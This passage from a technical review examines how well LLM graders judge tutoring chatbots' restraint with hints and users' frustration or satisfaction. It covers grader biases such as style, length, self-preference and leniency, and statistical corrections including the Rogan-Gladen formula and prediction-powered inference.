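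Burleigh and colleagues also used a model to check the chatbot's replies before students saw them and replace any that contained an inappropriate hint. In a test on the real conversations, GPT-5-mini as the checker reduced the share of such hints from 27.4% to 6.9%, while GPT-4o reduced it only to 20.9%. But GPT-5-mini also graded the results, so part of its advantage may be that its replies were judged by the same model. The researchers didn't have experts label the replacement replies.

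### Recognising mistakes

A tutor must notice what the student got wrong to choose a suitable hint, so metrics for restraint often include mistake recognition. Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis tested this in *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, a pilot study of Socratic tutoring, in which the tutor teaches mainly by asking questions. GPT-4o wrote six dialogues about moving a school's paper registers to a computer system, only three of which showed a Socratic tutor. Twelve people and LearnLM, a Google model trained for education, answered the same questions about each dialogue.

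| Quality | Typical κ between grader and a person |
|---|---|
| Encouraging tone | 0.97 |
| Guidance on the next step | 0.83 |
| Support without giving the answer | 0.62 |
| Natural conversation | 0.39 |
| Acknowledging the student's mistake | 0.28 |
| Identifying the student's mistake | 0.20 |

Pauzi and colleagues conclude that graders do well on surface qualities such as encouragement but struggle with subtler ones. The evidence for this is weak. Each κ compares the grader with one person on what seem to be only six dialogues, so a single disagreement can lower it from 1 to about 0.67. Only two of the twelve people had a background in education, and five weren't familiar with the Socratic method.

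Other results suggest the opposite. Zhao and colleagues' grader agreed with people at 0.94 on mistake recognition and 0.79 on scaffolding. In the BEA 2025 shared task, a competition to predict human labels of tutors' replies, the best macro F1 was about 0.72 for identifying mistakes and 0.58 for providing guidance. Many teams trained models for the task, so the competition doesn't test prompted graders alone. It also had no track for whether the tutor revealed the answer.

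The rubric may explain much of the difference. The pilot asked a one-line question about a whole dialogue, which could contain several mistakes or none. Zhao and colleagues asked about one reply at a time and defined what counts as a mistake, including when the student hesitates between a right and a wrong answer. Graders therefore don't seem generally unable to recognise mistakes. A developer who sees low agreement on this criterion should probably rewrite the criterion before looking for another grader.

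### Cooperative students and real ones

Neagu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade both the tutor and the student in more than 9,000 tutoring conversations. It rated the tutor's scaffolding from 1 (the tutor gives the answer directly) to 5 (the tutor asks a short question aimed at the student's exact difficulty). It also rated the student's uptake, which the researchers converted to a scale from −1 to 1. A high score means the student follows the tutor's lead, and a low score means the student ignores it and steers the conversation elsewhere.

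The scaffolding score was tested on 550 pairs of replies. In each pair, people had labelled one reply as good scaffolding and the other as poor. The grader scored the better reply higher in 516 pairs, tied 32 and got two wrong. This is strong evidence that a grader can tell clearly different replies apart, but it doesn't show that the grader can separate a 3 from a 4, or that its scores mean the same for every tutor.

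The data included the university course that Lee and colleagues studied, where the chatbot averaged only 1.67 out of 5. Two graders with different rubrics therefore found that this chatbot mostly told students the answer, which is some reason to trust the low scores.

The students' behaviour differed much more between the sources:

| Source of the conversations | Average scaffolding (1 to 5) | Average uptake (−1 to 1) |
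|---|---|---|
| Four tutoring benchmarks | 3.02 to 3.97 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Three real chatbots told to scaffold | 2.43 to 4.05 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Two real chatbots with no such instruction | 1.41 and 1.67 | −0.07 and −0.02 |

Students in benchmark conversations mostly answer the tutor's questions, while real students often ignore them or demand the solution. In one example, a chatbot guides the student well for several turns and then gives the answer as soon as the student insists. A benchmark full of cooperative students rarely tests tutors or graders on the moments when a tutor's restraint is most likely to fail.

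Among the real chatbots that were told to scaffold, more scaffolding didn't reliably come with more student uptake; the correlation was only 0.35. Neagu and colleagues argue that ignoring the tutor isn't always bad, because the student may know better what help they need. A metric that treats every ignored question as a failure would therefore penalise some sensible students and their tutors.

The uptake score needs a better check. Two people reviewed the grader's scores for 282 conversations and agreed with them 78.9% of the time on average, but seeing the scores first may have swayed their judgement. *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025), a toolkit for examining AI tutors, has a similar weakness, because users read GPT-5's assessments before reporting in a questionnaire how often they agreed with them.

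### A test for the remaining cases

Graders can reliably tell a full solution from a good guiding question when the two clearly differ. A capable grader with a clear rubric also usually detects when a tutor states a key step, though it can still miss some leaks, as Khan Academy's grader did. There is much weaker evidence that graders can judge partial hints, questions that already contain their answer, or whether the help suited the student. A developer could test these cases.

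The test should start with real conversations, including some where the student demands the answer. The tutor should sometimes hold back, because a sample like Lee and colleagues' contains almost no hints. The test also needs enough replies of each kind to measure the grader's accuracy precisely. If a grader catches 80 of 100 leaks, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly 72% to 88%.

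Several teachers would read each conversation up to the tutor's reply and write down how much help the student needed. They would then see the reply and label how much help it gave. This order would keep a persuasive reply from influencing their view of the student's needs. Adak and colleagues found little evidence on whether tutors adapt their help to the learner, and labelling the help needed and the help given separately would provide some.

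The developer can then change one detail at a time and see whether the grader's verdict changes when it should:

- The tutor names the next operation, once before the student has tried anything and once after a failed attempt. Under a rule that allows help after an attempt, only the earlier version is a leak.
- The tutor says "Subtract 5 from both sides", or asks "What do you get if you subtract 5 from both sides?" Under *The Assistance Dilemma*'s rule, both are leaks if the student hasn't tried anything.
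- The tutor asks a good question, with and without the answer in the next sentence. Only the version without the answer should count as scaffolded.

These pairs are cheap to write, and they test the grader on exactly the distinctions that an average agreement figure can hide.

A team could test whether an LLM grader prefers the same tutor as teachers do by borrowing the design of *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). Google's LearnLM team had 189 educators role-play as learners and talk to two models in turn, without knowing which was which. Then 206 experts judged which model had better supported the learner's goals. An LLM grader could judge the same pairs. However, educators who pretend to be stuck may not behave like students who want to finish their homework, and the experts' preferences don't measure how much anyone learned. Measuring learning would take a randomised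 trial of more and less restrained versions of the tutor.

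## Whether graders recognise user frustration

User frustration is harder to observe in a transcript than a tutor's hint, because users seldom say they are frustrated. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to search 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models, for signs of feedback such as "thank you" or "revise it". Only about 12.8% of the conversations contained any. In the rest, human raters and LLM graders have to infer the user's state from messages about something else.

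### Three things that resemble frustration

*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) follows the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz in defining frustration as an emotional state that arises when an obstacle keeps someone from satisfying a need. With a chatbot, the need is usually to complete a task, and the obstacle is something the chatbot does or fails to do.

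Negative sentiment, low satisfaction and task failure often occur together with frustration, but each can occur without it. Sentiment is a matter of wording, satisfaction is the user's verdict on the help, and task failure is an outcome. These invented conversations with a shop's support bot show how they come apart:

| Conversation | Negative wording | Low satisfaction | Task failure | Frustration with the bot |
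|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user is furious about a smashed parcel, and the bot refunds it at once. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The bot explains that a shoe is sold out, and the user says "ok, thanks". | No | Perhaps | Yes | Probably not |
| The bot suggests some dull gifts, and the user picks one. | No | Yes | No | No |
| The user types an order number four times and then gets the refund. | No | Probably | No | Probably |

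Hernandez Caralt and colleagues warn that converting satisfaction levels into frustration labels is error-prone. Most of the newer research measures satisfaction, so it provides only indirect evidence about frustration.

### Real calls to a booking system

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues work for a company whose automated system books appointments and transfers callers to the right department. They collected 555 real conversations from one week, 270 about appointments and 285 about transfers. Three in-house experts marked each conversation as frustrated or not. They agreed moderately (Fleiss' κ = 0.48), and the team settled the disagreements afterwards. The team did not use hang-ups or requests for a human as labels, because a frustrated caller may carry on and a contented one may hang up for another reason.

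The experts found frustration in about a third of the conversations. The table compares several ways of detecting it.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search for insults, swearing and negative words | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment model, last user turn | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Classifier using repetition, length and similar features | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
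| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation, two examples in the prompt | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The company was using the keyword search at the time. Its perfect precision means little, because at 1% recall it can have flagged only one or two conversations. Callers used about three words per turn and showed frustration mainly by repeating themselves. In one example, a caller who uses no angry words can only come after 6 p.m. because of work, but the system misses this and offers the next free slot.

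GPT-4o recognised user frustration better when it was given the whole conversation. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67 with only the last user turn, or to 0.75 with that turn and two examples. The sentiment model did worse with the whole conversation, partly because the system's apologies affected its classifications.

All the methods, including GPT-4o, had trouble with long negotiations over appointments. A caller who turns down Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday may just be busy on those days, but the graders often read the repeated "no" as frustration. The prompt may have contributed, because it lists rejected suggestions, repetition and long unresolved conversations as signs of frustration, although it also includes an instruction to expect some back and forth over appointments. A developer could add a rule that a refusal counts as frustration only if the system has ignored something the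 caller already said. The LLM graders also did poorly on conversations of up to three turns, which give them little evidence.

Adding two examples to the prompt barely changed GPT-4o's macro-F1 but greatly changed its errors. The share of calm conversations it wrongly flagged as frustrated fell from 17% to 3%, but it missed a third of the frustrated ones. As a result, the share of all conversations it flagged fell from about 43% to 24%.

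GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better on the clear cases. The study can't show whether even GPT-4o was as good as a person, because it compares the grader with the settled labels but doesn't report how well each expert matched labels settled by the others. The callers were also not asked how they felt.

The real calls were still a harder test than laboratory conversations. In a widely used research dataset, people talked to a simulated booking system to complete assigned tasks. They didn't need the booking, so they could tolerate a mistake, and they almost never asked for a human. An emotion classifier trained on that dataset caught at most 52% of the frustrated callers. Tutoring benchmarks have the same problem because their students are cooperative.

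### Rubrics learned from thumbs up and thumbs down

One way to bring users into the metric is to learn the rubric from their feedback. SPUR, a method that Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, introduced, did this for Microsoft's Bing Copilot:

1. An LLM reads conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and notes the likely reasons for each rating.
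2. It condenses the reasons into two lists of criteria, one for satisfaction and one for dissatisfaction.
3. An LLM scores new conversations on both lists. The total is the satisfaction score minus the dissatisfaction score.

*WildFeedback* adapted these lists. Its nine signs of dissatisfaction include requests for revision, complaints about factual errors and users feeling ignored. A developer can use the lists to see why a conversation scored badly, which a satisfaction rating alone doesn't show. However, the ratings come only from users who chose to press a button, and those who gave up without pressing it may have behaved differently.

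Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024) point out that SPUR may work less well when users give no such signals. Their method, RUBICON, tells the LLM what the chatbot is for, generates a large pool of criteria, and keeps those that best separate good conversations from bad. They tested it on 100 conversations with an assistant that helps programmers fix errors. Two of the researchers labelled the conversations by whether the assistant had given concrete help, so this was no longer a test of users' own satisfaction.

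RUBICON was right on 76% of the 50 test conversations, while SPUR's rubric, learned from the same training data, was right on 58%. Much of this gap came from how the grader scored each criterion. When Biyani and colleagues replaced SPUR's numerical scores with a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", its accuracy rose to 70%, and it reached 80% when the scoring prompt also described the task. The difference between 76% and 80% is only two verdicts, but the results suggest that a learned rubric may be less of a problem than the instructions for applying it.

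The rubrics also don't transfer easily. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested SPUR on three public sets of dialogues and got poor results. SPUR had no "neutral" category, so the researchers treated a range of middling scores as neutral, which may have hurt its performance.

### Ratings from the users themselves

A thumbs up comes only from users who choose to give one. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead collected ratings of every reply from all participants. The 115 Chinese speakers in the study planned meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with an AI assistant. After each conversation, they rated the assistant's replies from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), for 8,060 ratings in total. They were mostly satisfied. The average rating was 4.23, and only 16% of replies scored 3 or lower.

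The researchers then tested graders on 6,474 of these replies. All the LLM graders in the table used Qwen3-8B, a small model.

| Method | Weighted κ with the user | F1 for dissatisfied replies |
|---|---|---|
| LLM grader, no examples | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| LLM grader, detailed rubric | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| SPUR-style rubric | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Copying the user's rating of a similar past reply | 0.30 | 0.24 |
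| LLM grader with a memory of the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

These results are poor. A grader that called every reply dissatisfying would have an F1 of about 0.27 if the test replies had the same mix of ratings as the full set. The ordinary graders could not see the user's history, and copying one of the user's old ratings predicted that user's judgement better than any of them did. Hashemi and colleagues similarly found that an LLM asked directly about users' satisfaction did worse than a constant guess.

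The memory in the last row summarises how the user rated replies in other kinds of task. An LLM compares replies the user scored 3 with those scored 4, and those scored 4 with those scored 5, and writes down what seems to have made the difference. The grader uses these notes to score each new reply. Software then adjusts the grader's scores so that their spread resembles that of the user's past ratings.

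As may be true of LLM-Rubric, some of the improvement probably comes from learning which people rate generously rather than from finding the replies that made a user unhappy. The method also needs dozens of past ratings from each person, which few support bots have.

Using a stronger model with the memory raised agreement somewhat, from 0.34 for Qwen3-8B to 0.42 for GPT-5.4-mini on a sample of 20 users. Wang and colleagues don't report how a stronger model does without the memory, so it might also improve on the ordinary grader. They also didn't ask outside people to guess the ratings, so it's unclear whether a person reading the same conversations would have reached an agreement above or below 0.20.

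### Scoring what users do next

If graders can't tell how users feel, they may still be able to tell how users react. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, describe a metric that Alibaba uses for its chatbot. Its scale for "User Acceptance" relies on visible behaviour:

| Score | What the user does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Praises the answer or thanks the chatbot warmly |
| 4 | Asks a logical follow-up question, moves on to a similar task, or approves in the end despite some corrections |
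| 3 | Shows no view either way, or jumps between unrelated topics |
| 2 | Points out errors, asks for changes, repeats a question, or ends on a negative note after a good start |
| 1 | Insults the chatbot or rejects the answer completely |

Experts who applied this scale to 700 real sessions agreed closely with each other (α above 0.90). Qwen3-Max, used as a prompted grader, agreed less closely with the experts' labels (α = 0.73).

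BoRP does better without asking a model to write a score. It adds the rubric to the conversation, once followed by a score of 5 and once by a score of 1, and records the model's internal state at the end of each version. Subtracting one state from the other removes much of what they share, such as the topic. A regression fitted to the experts' labels then turns the difference into a score. With the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, this reached an α of 0.80, against 0.62 when the same model wrote its score as text. A smaller version matched Qwen3-Max and cost about $4 per 100,000 sessions instead of $124, which makes it practical to score every conversation. BoRP requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work with most commercial models.

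The close agreement doesn't show that the scores match users' feelings, because the labels came from experts. A user who silently gives up may get a 3, and one who asks a follow-up question because the answer was incomplete may get a 4. Someone who wants a small change to a good draft could get a 2, the same score as someone who has asked the same question three times. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well when users give no explicit feedback, and many of the frustrated callers in the booking study gave none.

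Such a scale may be enough for a team that only wants to find conversations that need attention. Reporting that "users repeated or corrected themselves in 12% of sessions" would be more accurate than reporting that "12% of users were frustrated".

### When people can't agree either

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) each labelled WildChat conversations as completed, partially completed or not completed, and they agreed on only 62% of them (κ = 0.25), even though task completion should be easier to judge than frustration because the request and the reply are both in the transcript. Their grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with one of them at κ = 0.29 and with the other at 0.12. By the usual standard, which is how well people agree with each other, the grader was as good as a person when compared with one researcher and worse when compared with the other.

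In just over half of the two researchers' disagreements, one labelled the conversation completed and the other labelled it not completed. Most of these conversations had no real task. The user typed "Hi" and the chatbot asked how it could help. One written rule would have settled most of these disagreements. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that the grader was mainly detecting whether the user had a concrete task, and they interpret its labels with caution.

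They had chosen equal numbers of conversations with each of the grader's labels. After adjusting for how common each label was, they estimate that the grader would agree with them on 72% and 81% of ordinary conversations. The adjusted figures are higher only because easy "completed" cases make up more of the total.

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) asked which of two booking conversations the user would find more satisfying. Two people and two LLM graders, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, judged each of 175 pairs.

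| | Grader and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, ties included | 59.0% (κ = 0.34) | 47.4% (κ = 0.19) |
| Agreement, ties excluded | 76.3% (κ = 0.53) | 65.1% (κ = 0.30) |

This comparison avoids the problem with pooled labels because it compares each grader with one person at a time. But the graders had an advantage when ties were counted. People called a tie in 22% of their ratings, often on different pairs, which lowered their agreement with each other. Gemma called a tie in only 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%, so ties lowered their agreement with a person mainly when that person called one. The graders' lead was about as large without ties, so ties can't be the whole explanation. The graders may also apply a shared idea of good service more consistently than any one person does.

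The lack of ties is itself a problem for a team comparing two versions of a support bot, because the graders will usually pick a winner even where people see no difference worth mentioning.

The users in these conversations were also LLMs, playing people with assigned personalities. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues describe the labels as an observer's judgement of presumed satisfaction. The graders matched the observers well, but there were no human users to confirm whether the observers were right.

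Researchers often check an LLM's ratings of user satisfaction against human judgement. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a DeepSeek model rated users' satisfaction from 1 to 5, and manual reviewers agreed with it in more than 87% of cases. The reviewers looked for thanks, complaints and corrections in the text. They could confirm that the model had read these signs correctly, but neither they nor the model could know the opinion of a user who hadn't expressed one.

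### Asking the person who wrote the text

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared emotion labels from LLMs and outside people with the writers' own labels, for social media posts rather than chats. They collected 729 posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27, plus "neutral". Six other people and five LLMs from 2023 and 2024 then labelled each post. Three of the six people shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

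| Compared with the author's labels | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The LLMs did better than people at identifying authors' emotions, mainly because they missed fewer of those the authors had reported. Neither group did well, though, as κ with the author ranged from 0 to 0.45 across the emotions. The LLMs agreed with one another more than the people did, but this consistency was a poor guide to how accurately they identified the author's emotions.

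If this holds for chatbots, a grader could disagree with the experts' labels and still be closer to what users felt. It may not hold, because people often write posts to express a feeling, but they write support requests to get something done. People's labels for their own posts are also imperfect, because they labelled posts up to a year old and were asked which emotions the post expressed, which may differ from what they felt when they wrote it.

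### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares labels from graders, users and outside raters for chatbot conversations. The booking study has graders and outside experts but no reports from callers, while Wang and colleagues have no outside raters.

A company with a support bot could pick conversations at random and ask the user, at a random point or just after the last message, how frustrated they feel. Separate questions would ask whether they are satisfied with the help and whether they got what they came for. Several outside raters and the grader would then read the transcript up to that point and predict the user's answers without seeing them. The company would compare how closely the grader agrees with the user to how closely each rater does.

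The most frustrated users are probably the least likely to answer. The company should therefore record who ignores the question, and could offer some of them a small payment to reply. Interrupting people may also annoy them, so the company should ask each person only once or twice. A few answers per person would still help distinguish users who always give high ratings from those whose mood changed during the conversation.

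If outside raters predict users' answers well and the grader doesn't, the developer should improve the prompt or change the model. If the grader does better than the raters, expert labels are the wrong standard for judging it. If both do badly, the transcript probably doesn't contain enough information, and the developer will have to keep asking users.

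## Whether a grader's errors can be measured and corrected

A developer who only wants to know what share of users were frustrated last week doesn't need every label to be right. It may be enough to estimate how often the grader is wrong and adjust the total. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies this approach to search results, using a small set of human labels to measure the LLM grader's bias and subtract it.

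Averaging scores over many transcripts corrects only some kinds of error. *Rating Roulette* (2025) documents random error, where a grader gives the same text different ratings on repeated runs. On a numerical scale, random errors cancel out over many transcripts if they are too high as often as too low. But if a grader always adds half a point, the average will be half a point too high however many transcripts it grades.

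With yes/no labels, even random mistakes can distort the result. Suppose users are frustrated in 10% of conversations and the grader gets a random tenth of its labels wrong. On average, in every 100 conversations it misses one frustrated user and wrongly flags nine calm ones, so the measured rate is 18%. Grading more conversations makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 10%.

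### Known biases and how to test for them

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes guidance on auditing graders that Google published in October 2026. The guidance recommends grading the same output several times to see whether the scores are stable, comparing the grader with experts using a chance-corrected measure, and using at least two different models as graders. Repeated grading finds only random errors, since a grader biased towards long replies may favour them every time.

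**Order of options.** When a grader compares two replies, the one it reads first may affect how it reads the second. This bias can't arise when a grader scores one reply at a time. You can test for it by swapping the replies and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik measured the bias in five graders, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, and found that it was at most 0.04, where zero means no bias.

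**Style.** Clear formatting can raise a reply's scores on unrelated criteria, which Google's guidance calls a halo effect. A developer can test for this by giving the grader the same content once as plain prose and once with headings and bullet points. Style bias was by far the largest bias in Soumik's tests, at 0.10 to 0.76, and graders mostly preferred the formatted version.

**Length.** A grader may mistake length for thoroughness. When replies were padded without being improved, three of Soumik's graders preferred the longer version (0.24 to 0.44), GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one (−0.12). *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) also found that one of its four graders had no length bias, and warns that a single figure for agreement with people can hide such differences. In tutoring, a grader biased towards length may favour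 full solutions over hints, which are usually shorter.

**Preference for related models.** Graders may favour replies from their own model. One proposed reason is that a model finds text in its own style more predictable and therefore rates it higher, even if it doesn't recognise the author. Counting how often a grader picks its own model's reply is a poor test, because that reply may really be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, instead keep the reply fixed and change the grader. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

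$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average rank from the other seven graders} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means that a model favours its own answer. The table shows four of the eight.

| Grader | How often it ranked its own answer above another | Self-preference, in places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 0.65 |
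| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always put its own answers first, but the other graders also ranked them very highly. Self-preference averaged 1.22 places out of a possible seven across all eight models, and 0.53 to 0.62 places in simulated consultations with patients. Removing the rubric barely changed self-preference, and telling the graders which model wrote each answer reduced it slightly, so hiding names does not correct it.

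Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with physicians, so it is unknown whether a model or its seven rivals judged that model's answers more accurately. Other studies found much smaller effects. Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted human scores for the same answers and found no measurable preference in any of three model families. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that two graders favoured their own family by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points and a third marked its family down by 2.8. *CAREBench* (2026), which used newer graders such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, reports modest leniency towards related models.

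Using a more capable grader may not reduce self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce it. A developer comparing chatbots built on different companies' models should, if possible, use a grader from a company that made none of them.

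Some graders are so lenient that they accept nearly everything. A developer can test for this by giving the grader replies that people have already found to be wrong. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the AICET research group at the National University of Singapore had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by school students. The models accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

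Raw agreement can hide this problem, as it did for the support-bot grader that never flagged anything. A lenient grader's scores also barely fall when a chatbot gets worse. For example, a grader might accept 96% of a tutor's correct feedback and reject 25% of its incorrect feedback. If the share of feedback that is correct then drops from 90% to 70%, the share the grader accepts falls only from 94% to 90%.

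Long rubrics can also make graders more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that told a parent to try giving a ten-year-old melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule on regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked it within a larger set. In every model tested, such inconsistency increased with the number of rules. A developer can check for this by running each criterion in a separate call and comparing the results with those from the full rubric.

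### Several graders can share a bias

Google's third recommendation, using several models, works only if they make different mistakes. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to graders whose outputs are highly correlated. If the errors of five equally accurate graders correlate at 0.6, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent graders.

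In the Singapore study, AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, majority voting did little to correct the graders' leniency, reducing the largest error in a model's estimated score from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four of the 14 graders objected reduced that error to 2.8%. This rule suits graders that are too lenient, but would probably increase the error of a group of strict graders. A statistical correction based on about 200 hours of human labelling worked best, reducing the error to 1.2%.

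Changing the prompt or procedure helps some graders more than others. The best combination of methods in Soumik's study raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the reference labels by 11.5 percentage points, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were not significant. No grader agreed with the labels more than 71% of the time.

### Correcting a measured rate

For a yes/no metric, the correction follows from counting the two ways in which a conversation can get flagged. Let $\theta$ be the true share of frustrated conversations and $p$ the share that the grader flags. The grader flags some frustrated conversations correctly and some calm ones by mistake:

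$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM graders.

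In the study of calls to a booking system by Hernandez Caralt and colleagues, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.83. Suppose 10% of callers are frustrated:

1. The grader correctly flags 0.96 × 10% = 9.6% of all conversations.
2. It wrongly flags 0.17 × 90% = 15.3%.
3. It therefore reports 24.9%, about two and a half times the true rate.
4. The formula gives (0.249 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.96 + 0.83 − 1) = 0.079 / 0.79 = 10%.

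The denominator, 0.79, is also the factor by which the grader shrinks real changes, so a 10-point drop in frustration would show up as 7.9 points.

With two examples in its prompt, the same grader had a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.97. At a true rate of 10%, it would report 9.3%, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. At a true rate of 30%, it would report 22%. If the raw rate matches the human rate in a single sample, the match may therefore be a coincidence.

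### When the error rates don't carry over

The formula works even if frustration becomes more or less common, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. It used GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not, and estimated the error rates from 164 pairs.

The assumption that a grader's error rates stay constant can fail even if nobody changes the grader. GPT-4o often mistook long appointment negotiations for frustration. If more callers need to negotiate next month, the grader will raise more false alarms, and a correction based on this month's specificity will be too small.

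Khan Academy's engagement metric is a clear case of such a failure. In the sample that Weatherholtz and colleagues used to check the grader, the counts for the label "constructive" were:

| | Expert: constructive | Expert: not constructive |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: constructive | 56 | 6 |
| Grader: not constructive | 16 | 266 |

Sensitivity is 56/72, or 0.778, and specificity is 266/272, or 0.978. In ordinary use, the grader gave the label to 0.7% of conversations. The formula then gives:

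$$\theta = \frac{0.007 + 0.978 - 1}{0.778 + 0.978 - 1} = \frac{-0.015}{0.756} \approx -0.02$$

A rate of minus 2% is impossible. It probably arose because the deliberately varied sample contained more borderline conversations than ordinary traffic does. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, because the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 1% to 5%, and even 1% would produce more labels than the 0.7% the grader gave.

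Replacing the negative number with zero would only hide the problem. A plausible result doesn't prove that the correction worked, either. In one of the six school districts, the grader gave the label to 5.0% of conversations, and the formula adjusts this to a plausible 3.7% using the same unsuitable error rates.

Fresh labels from ordinary conversations would fix this, but when a behaviour is rare, experts have to label many conversations. The grader called about 1,500 of roughly 211,000 conversations (0.7%) constructive. Experts could check a random 200 of these to estimate how many deserve the label, but they would also have to search the rest for conversations the grader missed. Even if they read 1,000 of the rest and found none, up to about 0.3% of the rest could still be constructive, which is large compared with the 0.7% the grader labelled.

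### Combining a few human labels with many grader scores

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of the same conversations that the grader scores, and the difference between the two on that sample corrects the grader's average on the rest:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI}} = \text{grader's rate on the rest} - (\text{grader's rate on the sample} - \text{people's rate on the sample})$$

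In an invented example, a support bot has 10,000 conversations, and people label 400 of them chosen at random. They find frustration in 44 (11%). The grader flags 104 of the same 400 (26%), including 42 of those 44, so it overstates the rate by 15 percentage points. It flags 25% of the other 9,600 conversations, and subtracting the 15 points gives an estimated frustration rate of 10%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and lets the grader adjust it:

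$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{PPI++}} = \text{people's rate on the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{grader's rate on the rest} - \text{grader's rate on the sample})$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the grader's labels follow the human labels. Here it is about 0.38, which gives 11% + 0.38 × (25% − 26%) = 10.6%. If the grader's labels were unrelated to the human labels, $\lambda$ would be close to zero and the result would be the human rate.

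Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods and prove that, in large samples, PPI has less random error than the sensitivity and specificity correction. Applying their variance formulas to the example gives these results:

| Method | Estimated frustration | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The 400 human labels alone | 11.0% | ± 3.1 points |
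| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | 9.7% | ± 4.8 points |
| PPI | 10.0% | ± 3.7 points |
| PPI++ | 10.6% | ± 2.6 points |

Two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than the human labels alone. PPI++ does better, but the grader's 9,600 extra verdicts improve precision only about as much as 170 more human labels would. Lee, Zeng and colleagues also found that none of seven graders on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for their correction to beat human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

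The older correction still has the practical advantage that a team can reuse the grader's error rates in later weeks if it has good reason to think they are stable, whereas PPI needs a random sample from each new set of conversations. With either method, the team can also use the grader's flags to choose which conversations to read, although many of the flags will be wrong.

PPI can also be used when people label smaller units than the metric measures. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* does this for search engines, where people judge single documents but the metric scores whole lists of results. A tutoring metric has a similar mismatch if teachers label single replies and the developer reports the share of conversations with a leak.

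### How many labels, and how wide an interval

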